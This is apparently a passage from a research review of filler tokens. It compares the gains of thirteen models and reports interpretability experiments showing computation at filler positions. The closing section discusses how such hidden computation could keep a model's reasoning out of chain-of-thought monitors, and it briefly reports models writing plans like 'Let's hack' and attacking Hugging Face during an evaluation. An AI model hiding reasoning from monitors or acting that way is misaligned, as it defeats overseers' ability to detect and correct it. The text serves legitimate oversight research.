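The benefit could also begin with a particular generation of models. Comparing successive models from one developer would show when it began but not why, because developers change the data, the architecture and the later stages of training at the same time.

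Filler tokens may help only when a model already has some ability at the task. This threshold would depend on both the model and the task, so the same model could be above it on multiplication and below it on nested arithmetic. Testing for it requires problems of graded difficulty, so that experimenters can compare models at the same baseline accuracy.

### Thirteen models on two tasks

Baherwani and colleagues made the widest comparison, giving 13 models ten solved examples and using a count from 1 to 100 as filler. The arithmetic problems nest five to seven operations, including whole-number division and remainders, on numbers between −99 and 99. The multiplication problems use four-digit numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent with an immediate answer and with filler, and the change in percentage points.

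| Model | Arithmetic | Change | Multiplication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 ± 2.4 → 91.7 ± 3.1 | +30.0 | 65.7 ± 1.5 → 72.8 ± 1.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 ± 1.7 → 61.7 ± 1.6 | +10.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 → 97.0 ± 0.6 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 ± 1.6 → 57.0 ± 1.6 | +11.2 | 71.8 ± 1.4 → 81.8 ± 1.2 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 ± 1.5 → 40.2 ± 1.6 | +8.7 | 61.0 ± 1.5 → 65.8 ± 1.5 | +4.8 |
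| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 ± 1.3 → 26.2 ± 1.9 | +3.0 | 33.2 ± 1.5 → 30.9 ± 1.4 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 ± 0.1 → 99.9 ± 0.1 | +0.1 | 98.5 ± 0.4 → 100.0 ± 0.0 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 ± 1.5 → 32.7 ± 1.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 ± 1.4 → 77.9 ± 1.4 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 ± 1.4 → 22.8 ± 1.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 ± 0.9 → 95.1 ± 0.7 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 ± 1.2 → 16.0 ± 1.3 | −2.9 | 99.3 ± 0.3 → 99.2 ± 0.3 | −0.1 |
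| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 ± 1.1 → 14.1 ± 1.1 | +0.6 | 77.0 ± 1.3 → 82.7 ± 1.2 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 ± 1.0 → 12.6 ± 1.0 | +0.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 → 35.8 ± 1.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 ± 1.0 → 13.4 ± 1.1 | +1.5 | 42.2 ± 1.6 → 39.2 ± 1.5 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 ± 1.0 → 9.7 ± 0.9 | −1.3 | 69.6 ± 0.5 → 69.2 ± 0.5 | −0.4 |

The asterisks mark models that do not accept prefilled text, so discarded answers may have distorted their scores. The problem is most serious for Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic. GPT-5.2 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its margin with filler on arithmetic corresponds to only about 540 answers.

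Although the paper calls its margins 95% intervals, most of them match one standard error for 1,000 problems. (Qwen3-235B's multiplication margins match one standard error for about 10,000 answers.) With 1,000 problems, the standard error of a change in a mid-range score is about two points, so a change of less than four points could easily be chance. A paired test might detect smaller effects, but it requires the number of answers that changed, which the table doesn't give.

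By this standard, three models without an asterisk (Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) gain on arithmetic. None of the seven open-weight models, listed from DeepSeek V3.2 onward in the table, does. But on multiplication, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick gain clearly, and GLM-4.7 is borderline.

### Size does not sort the models

The developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT have not published their models' sizes, so only the open-weight models provide evidence about parameter count. GLM-5, one of the largest of these, has about 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion per token, according to its developer. It gained nothing on multiplication, while Llama 4 Maverick gained 5.7 points with about 400 billion parameters and only 17 billion in use per token. GLM-4.7, about half the size of GLM-5, also did better with filler than GLM-5. No threshold in either total parameters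 or parameters used per token separates the models that gained from those that did not.

Brauer and colleagues found a similar exception. Filler raised Qwen3 480B's score from 43% to 47% on questions about the letters of a name, but didn't improve its score on addition. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 improved on both. They conclude that the benefit is not universal among mixture-of-experts models of comparable size.

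The results within a single model are a bigger problem for the size explanation. Filler tokens helped Kimi K2.5 on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic. Yet they raised its score by 15 points on the systems of equations from Brauer and colleagues, which also need several steps of arithmetic. Since the model had a trillion parameters in every case, any size threshold would have to vary by task.

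The scale at which the benefit begins would have to vary with the filler too, because other sequences helped Qwen3-235B on multiplication even though the count from 1 to 100 did not. That model's row in the table therefore applies only to one filler on two tasks.

For smaller models, the main evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, whose smallest model gained the most. Their results with rows of spaces on the exam questions in MMLU do not form a trend in either direction:

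| Model | No filler | Best score with up to 1,024 spaces |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 82.7% |

The two smallest models received at most 256 spaces. The benefit is present at 1.7 billion parameters, absent at 4 billion and present again at 8 billion. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. The larger one gained a quarter of a percentage point, about 35 of the 14,079 questions. Even if that gain were reliable, two sizes would be too few to locate a threshold.

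Jang and colleagues think filler helps small models make up for their limited capacity, while Baherwani and colleagues expect hidden reasoning to become more robust as models grow. Their data can't settle the disagreement, because the largest model in the first study has 32 billion parameters and the smallest open-weight model in the second has 235 billion. The studies also used different kinds of question, and the first gave its models no solved examples.

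### Checkpoints and generations

In one experiment that held model size constant, Jang and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the science benchmark ARC with 64 line breaks as filler. The line breaks lowered accuracy for most of pretraining. Accuracy with filler did not reach the baseline until the middle of the second and final pretraining stage, after about 5 trillion tokens, and then slightly exceeded it. It stayed about one point above the baseline at all 14 checkpoints tested during the instruction tuning that followed.

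A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For OLMo-2, this puts the crossover at about 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²), or 4 × 10²³ operations. This is the closest thing to a measured threshold for untrained filler, but compute may not have caused it. In the second stage of training, OLMo's developers switch to a smaller, more carefully selected body of text with more mathematics, and they lower the learning rate as the stage proceeds. Any of these changes could have caused the crossover.

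The effect is also small. One point on ARC is about 12 of 1,172 questions, which is less than one standard error. The 14 checkpoints all answered the same questions with similar weights, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be.

Across models, more training compute does not reliably bring the benefit. DeepSeek reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, counting only active parameters. Qwen3-235B's developer reports 36 trillion tokens and 22 billion active parameters, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek V3.2, which builds on V3 with comparatively little extra pretraining, gained seven points on multiplication from the same number of filler tokens that had no effect on Qwen3-235B.

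Newer releases also did not always gain more. GLM-4.7 improved by 4.3 points on multiplication, while its successor GLM-5 dropped by 3.0. The two changes differ by about 2.4 standard errors, which would be notable if this were the only comparison in the table. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, gained on a task where GLM-5, from February 2026, did not.

Kimi K2 and K2.5 make a cleaner comparison because they are the same size and differ mainly in training. On the sum of two atomic numbers, Brauer and colleagues measured gains of about eight points for K2 and nine for K2.5, although K2.5 was already better at the task. Both the models and the tests changed between 2023 and 2025, so it would help to run the multiplication test, with the same ten examples, on a downloadable model from 2023.

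### Can the scoring create a threshold?

Even if filler seemed to start helping at a particular scale, the apparent jump might come from how experimenters score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about emergent abilities in general, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They observed that sudden jumps tend to appear under all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, which counts a number with one wrong digit as completely wrong. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, the jumps became smooth improvements.

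Filler tokens could improve per-digit accuracy equally in every model and still appear to help only strong models when multiplication is scored on the whole answer. Suppose the product of two four-digit numbers has eight digits, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁸. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.65 lifts whole-answer accuracy from 1.7% to 3.2%, which an experimenter could easily miss, while raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts it from 43% to 66%.

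One way to reduce the distortion is to compare models in log-odds. For an accuracy p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

that is, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A given shift in log-odds multiplies this ratio by the same factor wherever the model starts.

On this scale, some differences in the table nearly disappear. Opus 4.5 gained 10 points on multiplication and Kimi K2.5 gained 3.1, but their shifts are 0.57 and 0.52. Opus went from 2.5 right answers for every wrong one to 4.5, and Kimi went from 11.5 to 19.4. If we assume that errors in each digit are independent, both models also make about 40% fewer errors per digit. Kimi's shift is less certain, with a standard error of about 0.19, but its smaller gain in points isn't evidence that it benefits less.

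Calculated from the accuracies above, the shifts for the ten models that accept prefilled text are as follows.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.44 | +0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.38 | +0.21 |
| GLM-5 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | +0.36 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.02 | +0.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.03 | +0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.08 | +0.38 |
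| Qwen3-235B | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.20 | −0.13 |

Most of these shifts have a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, and it is larger where accuracy is close to 100%.

On arithmetic, the scoring does not explain why some models gained and others didn't. A shift of 0.45, the size of Opus 4.5's, would have raised GLM-4.7 from 12.4% to about 18%, but it scored 12.6%. One model could be unlucky, but the seven open-weight models have an average shift of −0.04, with a standard error of about 0.05, while the three closed models all lie between 0.38 and 0.45. This gap is real and would look like a threshold if arithmetic were the only task. On multiplication, however, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick all have larger shifts than Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's estimate is very uncertain because its score is so close to 100%.

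The shift varies more across tasks for a single model, DeepSeek V3, than it does across the ten models in the table. In the tests by Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3's best results correspond to shifts of about 0.17 for adding two atomic numbers, 0.40 for letters of a name, 0.78 for one fact plus a number, and 1.24 for systems of equations. Picking the best filler length exaggerates the shifts somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a sevenfold difference.

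Log-odds are still calculated from right and wrong answers, so they can't show an improvement that never changes an answer. With open-weight models, experimenters can instead measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Baherwani and colleagues did this for Qwen3-235B on multiplication. With ten solved examples, digits of pi left its accuracy at about 70% but raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.33, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 1.4. The count raised it by 0.085, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.9%. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' point, since filler had an effect that did not show up in accuracy.

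The effect may not be useful, though. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand adds 2.3 to its log-probability, but the model will still get the question wrong. The average log-probability can therefore rise mainly because the model has become less confident in its mistakes. Without solved examples, the count raised the log-probability by 0.63, and by the same amount when the filler could not attend to the question, so that improvement can't have come from working on the problem at the filler positions.

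### Floors and ceilings

If filler raised every model's log-odds of answering correctly by 0.45, the gain in accuracy would still rise and then fall as models improved on a fixed task. A model with 1% accuracy would gain about half a percentage point, one with 50% would gain 11 points, and one with 99% would gain less than half a point. Testing successive models on the same problems could therefore make the benefit seem to begin at one ability level and end at another, even though filler shifted the log-odds equally for every model.

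At the upper end, GPT-5.5 answered 99.8% of the arithmetic problems correctly without filler, so its gain of 0.1 points doesn't show whether it can use filler. On multiplication, its errors fell from 15 in 1,000 to none with filler, which is unlikely to be luck. But this model did not accept a prefilled answer, and its baseline is surprisingly high, given that GPT-5.2 scored only 23% and 33% on the two tasks. Some of GPT-5.5's improvement could come from reasoning before it answers, even though the experimenters switched reasoning off. They acknowledge that they could not control how each provider runs its models.

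Baherwani and colleagues argue that filler requires a minimum baseline capability. Their evidence is that when they also ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it solved only 0.9% of the arithmetic problems, and no filler made any difference. But a shift of 0.45 in log-odds would have raised its score to just 1.4%, or five more correct answers in 1,000, and detecting that reliably would take several thousand problems. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues used a larger test set to show that small GPT-3 models that had seemed to have no ability at a task did have some.

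Without solved examples, the same model scored 0.0% on multiplication with or without filler. That score doesn't show a lack of ability either, because the model scored 90.6% with ten examples. It probably failed to give its answer in the required form.

Comparing models with similar baselines is a better test, and it doesn't support a common minimum baseline above which filler tokens help. On nested arithmetic, Sonnet 4.5 started at 31.5% and gained nearly nine points, while DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% and gained nothing. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 started at 31.1% and gained 30 points. Kimi K2 started at 18.4% and gained 18 points, though on an easier version of the task.

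There may still be a minimum model scale for particular operations. The equations require doubling or tripling a number and then adding or subtracting a small one, whereas nested arithmetic includes division and remainders and uses more operations. A model might need to perform each operation fairly reliably before extra positions help it combine them. Testing this would require measuring accuracy on single operations and then lengthening the problems one operation at a time.

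### The missing size sweep

No one has found a threshold in any of the four senses. A search for one in parameter count would test a single model family, such as Qwen3, which ranges from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The 235-billion model is a mixture of experts and the small ones are not, so the comparison would be cleanest up to 32 billion. Each model should get problems that range from easy to very hard for it, with the fillers and their lengths fixed in advance and filler before the question as a control. Recording the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy would show whether a benefit that seems to begin suddenly actually grows gradually with model size.

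A limited search found no sweep of this kind, and no filler test of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Testing those models would extend the comparison between generations, but it would probably require harder problems. GPT-5.5 already has almost no room to improve on either task, so a gain from filler may only be measurable in newer models on five-digit multiplication or harder problems.

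## What models compute at the filler positions

Accuracy scores don't explain why filler raises DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 30 points on systems of equations but does nothing for Qwen3-235B on nested arithmetic. To find out, researchers have to read the vectors at the filler positions, or change them and see whether the answer changes. That requires access to a model's internals, so all the evidence comes from open-weight models and none from Claude or Gemini.

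There are two competing explanations for why filler tokens help. The model may work on the question at the filler positions and use the result when it answers, or the filler may act as a cue that changes the model's state or attention in a way that helps regardless of the question.

### What separates the two explanations

In each attention layer, the answer position takes a weighted average of the values stored at the positions it can read. If the filler tokens together receive a share w of the weight, the result is

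(1 − w) · r + w · f

where r is the average over everything else in the prompt and f is the average over the filler. Adding filler therefore reduces the contribution of the question and the solved examples, and it also adds f.

Part of f is the same for every problem, and part may vary with the problem. If the model looks up silicon's atomic number at a dot, the result, 14, belongs to the varying part. If filler is only a cue, the varying part doesn't matter, and the benefit comes from the constant part, from the smaller weight on everything else, or from the greater distance between question and answer. Both explanations could be true of the same model. But each experiment changes only some of these quantities, which limits what it can show.

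### Following 77 + 35 through DeepSeek V3

Brauer and colleagues first measured how DeepSeek V3 distributes attention from the answer position on questions like the silicon one. With or without filler, 70% to 90% goes to the instructions and the solved examples. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With ten dots, the question's share in that layer falls to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13%. With 100 dots, the filler receives 18%.

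Any added token takes some attention away from the others, but most of the 13% that went to the ten dots came from the question. If it had come evenly from all the other tokens, the question would have kept about 14%. In the middle layers, the filler positions give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question, and the later ones give about a fifth of theirs to earlier filler. Information seems to move from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

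Attention weights show where information could flow but not what it is. To identify the information, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to questions that add two atomic numbers. At every layer and position, they checked which number the model's output layer would rank highest. One of their examples adds the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35) to get 112.

On questions the model answered correctly after ten dots, the first fact was easiest to read near the start of the filler, the second later, and the sum at the answer position.

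| Value | Where it was easiest to read | Share of examples in which it ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| First fact (77) | the label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (35) | a dot, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (112) | the answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The best place to read the first fact is the label that introduces the dots in the prompt, rather than any of the dots. The label is the same for every problem, so it also counts as filler, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the first few tokens after the question and how much from the dots.

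Brauer and colleagues ran these tests on a version of DeepSeek V3 compressed to four bits per weight. When they repeated the readout at the model's original precision, the first fact and the sum peaked in the same places, and the second fact peaked four positions later. Kimi K2 had a similar layout.

Without filler, the sum is again easy to read at the answer position, but the two facts are faint and not clearly separated. Filler therefore seems to let the model represent each fact in a separate place.

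When the model gets the answer wrong, both facts can usually still be read from the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readouts across the filler and found that the two facts were the top two numbers in 55% of wrong answers and 34% of correct ones. The correct sum was in the top two for 2% of wrong answers and 22% of correct ones. The facts rank higher in wrong answers because the sum is less often there to displace them. On a question like the one above, the model has typically found 77 and 35 but failed to add them.

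The sum's absence is unsurprising, since a model about to give a different number would probably not represent 112. The presence of the two facts is more informative, because a wrong answer could also have come from recalling an element incorrectly. That kind of failure does occur on questions about capital cities. In Kimi K2, the capital's name was among the top two decoded words in 58% of correct answers but only 42% of wrong ones.

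### Moving the filler from one problem to another

Finding 77 in a vector does not show that the model uses it, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether it does by transplanting part of the KV cache.

Suppose the target question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (76), and a donor question asks for the atomic number of iron plus 62 (88). The experimenter runs the model on both, then replaces the target's stored keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's in every layer, leaving the target's question in place. Because both prompts have the same filler and the same 62, the transplant changes only the part of f that varies with the fact. If the answer position uses that part, 88 should become more likely.

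Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible next tokens. The effect also appeared with shorter rows of dots and with counts, and it grew as the filler got longer.

The model gave the donor's answer outright in only 13% of cases. One likely reason is that the answer position can still read the target's question directly, so the target's answer competes with the donor's. Another is that the model gets some donor questions wrong, so their filler may not lead to the right answer even in the original prompt. The figure rose to 22% when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

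The result also holds for values the model has to calculate. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking. The transplant changed the model's answer 35% of the time but produced the donor's answer only 6% of the time. Most changes therefore just spoiled the calculation, but damage alone would not make the donor's answer so much more likely.

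The two-fact questions provide the best control. Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions that shared one fact and differed in the other. Each question had 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions. They then transplanted either only the positions where the logit lens had found the differing fact in more than 15% of examples, or only the remaining positions.

| Fact that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given outright |
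|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | the 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | the 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Replacing 12 positions had 93% of the effect of replacing all 53, while replacing the other 41 had very little effect. If transplants worked mainly by disturbing the model, replacing 41 positions should have had a larger effect than replacing 12. The logit lens had picked out the right positions, so in this case the information it could decode was mostly the information the model used.

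These experiments show that DeepSeek V3 stores information about the problem at the filler positions and uses it to answer, but not that this is why filler raises accuracy. Without filler, the model does the same lookups elsewhere, so filler may partly move work that would have happened anyway. A more direct test would replace what the model stores at the filler positions for each problem with an average over many problems. If accuracy stayed as high as with ordinary filler, the benefit would have to come from what those positions store regardless of the problem.

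### When the filler cannot see the question

Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication while blocking the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler, but the filler could no longer hold any information about the question.

With no solved examples, the model scored 57.3% when it answered immediately and 60.9% with a count as filler. It still scored 60.7% with the block in place, so the gain did not come from work on the multiplication at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or that the shift in token positions may help.

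The result also holds when the prompt includes solved examples. With ten examples, adding random numbers as filler raised accuracy from 63.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy was 67.5% when the filler couldn't attend to the question. In another run of the same comparison, accuracy was 68.4% when the filler couldn't attend to anything before it, two points higher than with unblocked filler.

These differences are small, and results vary considerably between runs. Four runs with nominally the same set-up, using a count as filler and no solved examples, scored between 47.2% and 50.8%. Their baselines were around 42%, about 15 points below the 57.3% in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why. In one of these runs, preventing the filler tokens from attending to each other lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the tokens build on one another, but a drop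 of that size is within the variation between runs. The finding that the gain persists without access to the question is more reliable because it recurs in several comparisons.

### Animals and Fibonacci numbers

Qwen3-235B gains more from filler when it counts the variables in a short piece of code. Lists of animals help it considerably on this task, and Fibonacci numbers help only a little. Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the difference arises. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but, at one layer, replaced the vectors at all the filler positions with those from a run with animals. They measured how much of the gap the patch closed:

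recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

where each term is an accuracy. A value of 1 means that the patched run did as well as the run with animals.

| Layer patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit originates in the early layers, but the high value at layer 0 is expected under any explanation. The vectors there apparently contain little beyond each token's identity, so patching all of them amounts to putting the animals back into the prompt.

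A patch at layer 30 still works fully, even though the Fibonacci vectors remain in place in all the layers below it. By layer 70, patching no longer helps. This suggests that later positions read information from the filler mostly between layers 30 and 70 of the model's 94 layers.

They could still be reading either a result or a cue. The patch can't distinguish the two, because the vectors from the run with animals contain both the part that is the same for every problem and any part that varies. Patching in vectors from a run with animals on a different piece of code would separate them. If that patch also closed the gap, the animals would be acting as a cue.

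The order of the filler matters too. Fifty tokens of animals followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the advantage of animals alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. This is compatible with either explanation, because early filler can influence later filler but not vice versa.

### Why readable information may go unused

Baherwani and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the correct number of variables from the filler vectors. They averaged the vectors over all filler positions because a single position gave no meaningful signal. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animals and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing.

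The vectors thus contain more information about the answer when the filler helps more. But a probe learns to use anything that correlates with the answer. Longer pieces of code probably contain more variables, for instance, so a probe that detected length would do better than chance even if the model had not counted anything at those positions. The rest of the network also may not use information that a probe can find, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge.

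When DeepSeek V3 gets the sum of two atomic numbers wrong, both numbers are still readable in the filler, often more clearly than when it gets the sum right. A model can therefore have information without using it well. It may also use information that the logit lens can't read, because the lens detects only what resembles the vocabulary in the output layer. Only an intervention such as a transplant can show whether the answer depends on a particular value.

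### A shift in activations

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) give a detailed account of how meaningless tokens might help even if the model doesn't use them to work on the question. They insert a row of slashes between the instructions and the question, and the model then writes out its reasoning. The slashes aren't filler in the strict sense, because they come before the question and the answer follows a chain of thought.

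Shi and colleagues start from the same formula as above, applied to the tokens of the question. Identical slashes have nearly identical values, so they push every question token's attention output in about the same direction, while the other tokens' contributions shrink slightly. Shi and colleagues found this pattern only in the first layer. They argue that it spreads out the activations in that layer's feedforward step, leaving fewer close to zero. Digits and operators have an unusually high share of near-zero activations, and strengthening these activations could help on mathematics.

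To test the idea, Shi and colleagues removed the slashes and instead pushed near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero by random amounts. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4% normally, 75.0% with slashes and 73.4% with the altered activations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0%, 44.9% and 45.8%. The gains are similar, and altering the activations adds no token positions, so this kind of improvement may not require extra positions.

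However, similar gains don't prove a shared mechanism, and both methods depend on well-chosen settings. In different parts of the paper, Llama 3.1 8B also scores 35.4%, 41.8% and 43.0% on the same benchmark without any added tokens. This spread is larger than any gain from slashes there.

This account can't explain most of the results for filler placed after the question. Causal masking prevents this filler from affecting how the model processes the question's tokens, which is where Shi and colleagues locate the effect. The filler could affect the answer position in a similar way, but nobody has tested that. Filler before the question barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 and did not help the models that Brauer and colleagues tested. If a general shift in activations caused these models' gains from filler after the question, filler before the question should have helped too.

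### Which explanation fits which model

The evidence suggests that DeepSeek V3 does computation at the filler positions, at least on two-fact questions, one-fact questions and systems of equations. The transplants changed only the part of the filler that depends on the problem, and the model's answer changed to match. Kimi K2 probably works similarly, but the only evidence for this comes from the logit lens.

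On multiplication, Qwen3-235B still gains from filler that has no access to the question, which suggests that the filler acts as a cue or has some other general effect. On variable counting, the same model may be benefiting from such an effect or using the filler positions to work on the question. For Claude and Gemini, researchers can vary only the prompt. Opus 4.5 benefits clearly only when the filler comes after the question, so the gain doesn't come simply from a longer prompt, but filler just before the answer could still be acting as a cue.

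The disagreement may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Looking up an atomic number gives a single value that fits in one vector and is easy to name. Four-digit multiplication requires many partial products and carries, and a model may have no good way to split them between positions. Filler also helped DeepSeek V3 more, adding 18 points on one-fact questions and 30 on systems of equations. In the masking experiments, its effect on Qwen3-235B ranged from a gain of about nine points to a small loss. A general cue could account for a few points but would be unlikely to double the score on systems of equations.

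Neither group ran the other's test. To show whether the models really differ, researchers could prevent DeepSeek V3's filler tokens from attending to the question and transplant filler between Qwen3-235B's multiplication problems.

### Filler and written reasoning on the same equations

Brauer and colleagues compared three ways DeepSeek V3 can solve the systems of equations. In the earlier example, where bec is 50 and the model must find 2cad − 29, it needs the values 50, 100, 79, 158 and finally 129.

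When the model answers immediately, these values all appear at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values follow the same layer order but are spread across the filler positions. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value instead becomes readable just before the model writes it down. The filler pattern therefore looks like the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions, rather than a written derivation with the words removed, as one would expect from the limit on serial depth.

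Some values are easier to find in the filler than others. In problems of this type, the value corresponding to 79 ranked among the top five numbers 95% of the time, compared with 42% for the 100 before it and 22% for the 50 given in the prompt. The model may mainly keep the results it will use again, although the logit lens might simply detect some values better than others.

The comparison of the three layouts uses averages over 500 problems per condition. If 79 appeared at the fifth dot in one problem and the twentieth in another, the average would look spread out even though each problem used only one dot. Brauer and colleagues present the comparison as a visual one on a single task and do not claim that the model uses different algorithms.

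### How filler could help with several steps

If filler adds no serial depth, it is unclear why it helps with questions that need one result before the next. Models are usually thought to answer such questions by finding the intermediate entity in early layers and using it in later ones. *Hopping Too Late* supports this account, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning research, describes it as a recurring result. In the model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the intermediate entity is highly probable by layer 5, and the final answer becomes more probable only in later layers.

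On this view, filler could help by letting the first step finish in an earlier layer, leaving more layers for the second. Testing this would require comparing the layer at which the intermediate value first appears with and without filler. The peaks at layers 50 and 51 in DeepSeek V3 don't show where the value first appears, because a value may exist well before the layer where it is easiest to read.

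The steps may also occur in a less regular order than this suggests. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the final answer to three-step questions first became readable at the last token at about layer 5 on average, while the two intermediate entities first became readable there at about layers 10 and 11. These results cover only questions the model answered correctly. The model may sometimes recall the answer by association without working through the steps. If so, some gains on multi-step questions might come from better recall rather than faster reasoning.

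Three other explanations avoid the depth limit, and all of them are conjectures so far.

Parallel retrieval has the most direct support, since DeepSeek V3 places the two atomic numbers at different filler positions and uses both. But retrieval doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on that task, because the model usually has both facts even when its answer is wrong, and filler adds only about three points. Separate positions might still help by keeping 77 and 35 from interfering with each other when the model adds them. Extra positions for retrieval could help more on the questions about capitals, where the model sometimes fails to find the name.

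Filler might also let a model attempt the same step several times. The first atomic number is readable at 12 of the 53 filler positions, so the answer position may be able to combine several copies of it. If five attempts were independent and each was right 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time. But attempts at neighboring dots are unlikely to be independent, because they use the same weights and the same question. Their errors would tend to coincide, which could be one reason longer rows soon stop helping.

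Baherwani and colleagues propose a different version, in which the model explores several candidate answers at once. They call the idea speculative and base it on Qwen3-235B, where reinforcement learning improved the best of eight attempts more than a single attempt. They suggest testing it by sampling many answers from the same stored filler states.

The model might also benefit from processing the definitions again with the question in context. The question comes after all the definitions, so when the model processes "bec = 50", it has no information about which variable the question will ask for. At the dots, it can return to the definitions, use the ones needed to find cad, and ignore the rest. This would fit the large gain on equations, and it resembles what happens when the prompt repeats the question.

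Re-reading explains the gains on other tasks less well. In the question about the last letter of Haryana's capital, the state's name comes at the very end, so the model has already processed the rest of the request when it reaches the name, and re-reading should add little. Filler still raised DeepSeek V3's score on such questions by nine points. A simple experiment could measure how much re-reading contributes to the gain on equations by asking for 2cad − 29 before listing the definitions. The model would then have the question in context as it processed each definition, and filler should help less.

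## What hidden computation means for monitoring a model's reasoning

When DeepSeek V3 retrieves 77 and 35 at a row of dots, someone who reads only the dots can't tell which numbers it used. That hardly matters for a sum of atomic numbers, but it would matter if the model did the same with reasoning that an overseer needed to see. The argument for concern goes as follows:

1. Overseers check for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought.
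2. This works only if the reasoning behind the behavior appears there.
3. Some models do useful computation at tokens that contain no information about the problem.
4. The chain of thought may therefore be an incomplete record of the model's reasoning.

### What overseers expect to find in the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious interactions, which the developer can then block or review. When models misbehave, their plans often appear openly in the chain of thought, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Developers now use such monitors on deployed models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all of the model's external work that involves tools. Investigators also rely on chains of thought. After several OpenAI models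 attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*).

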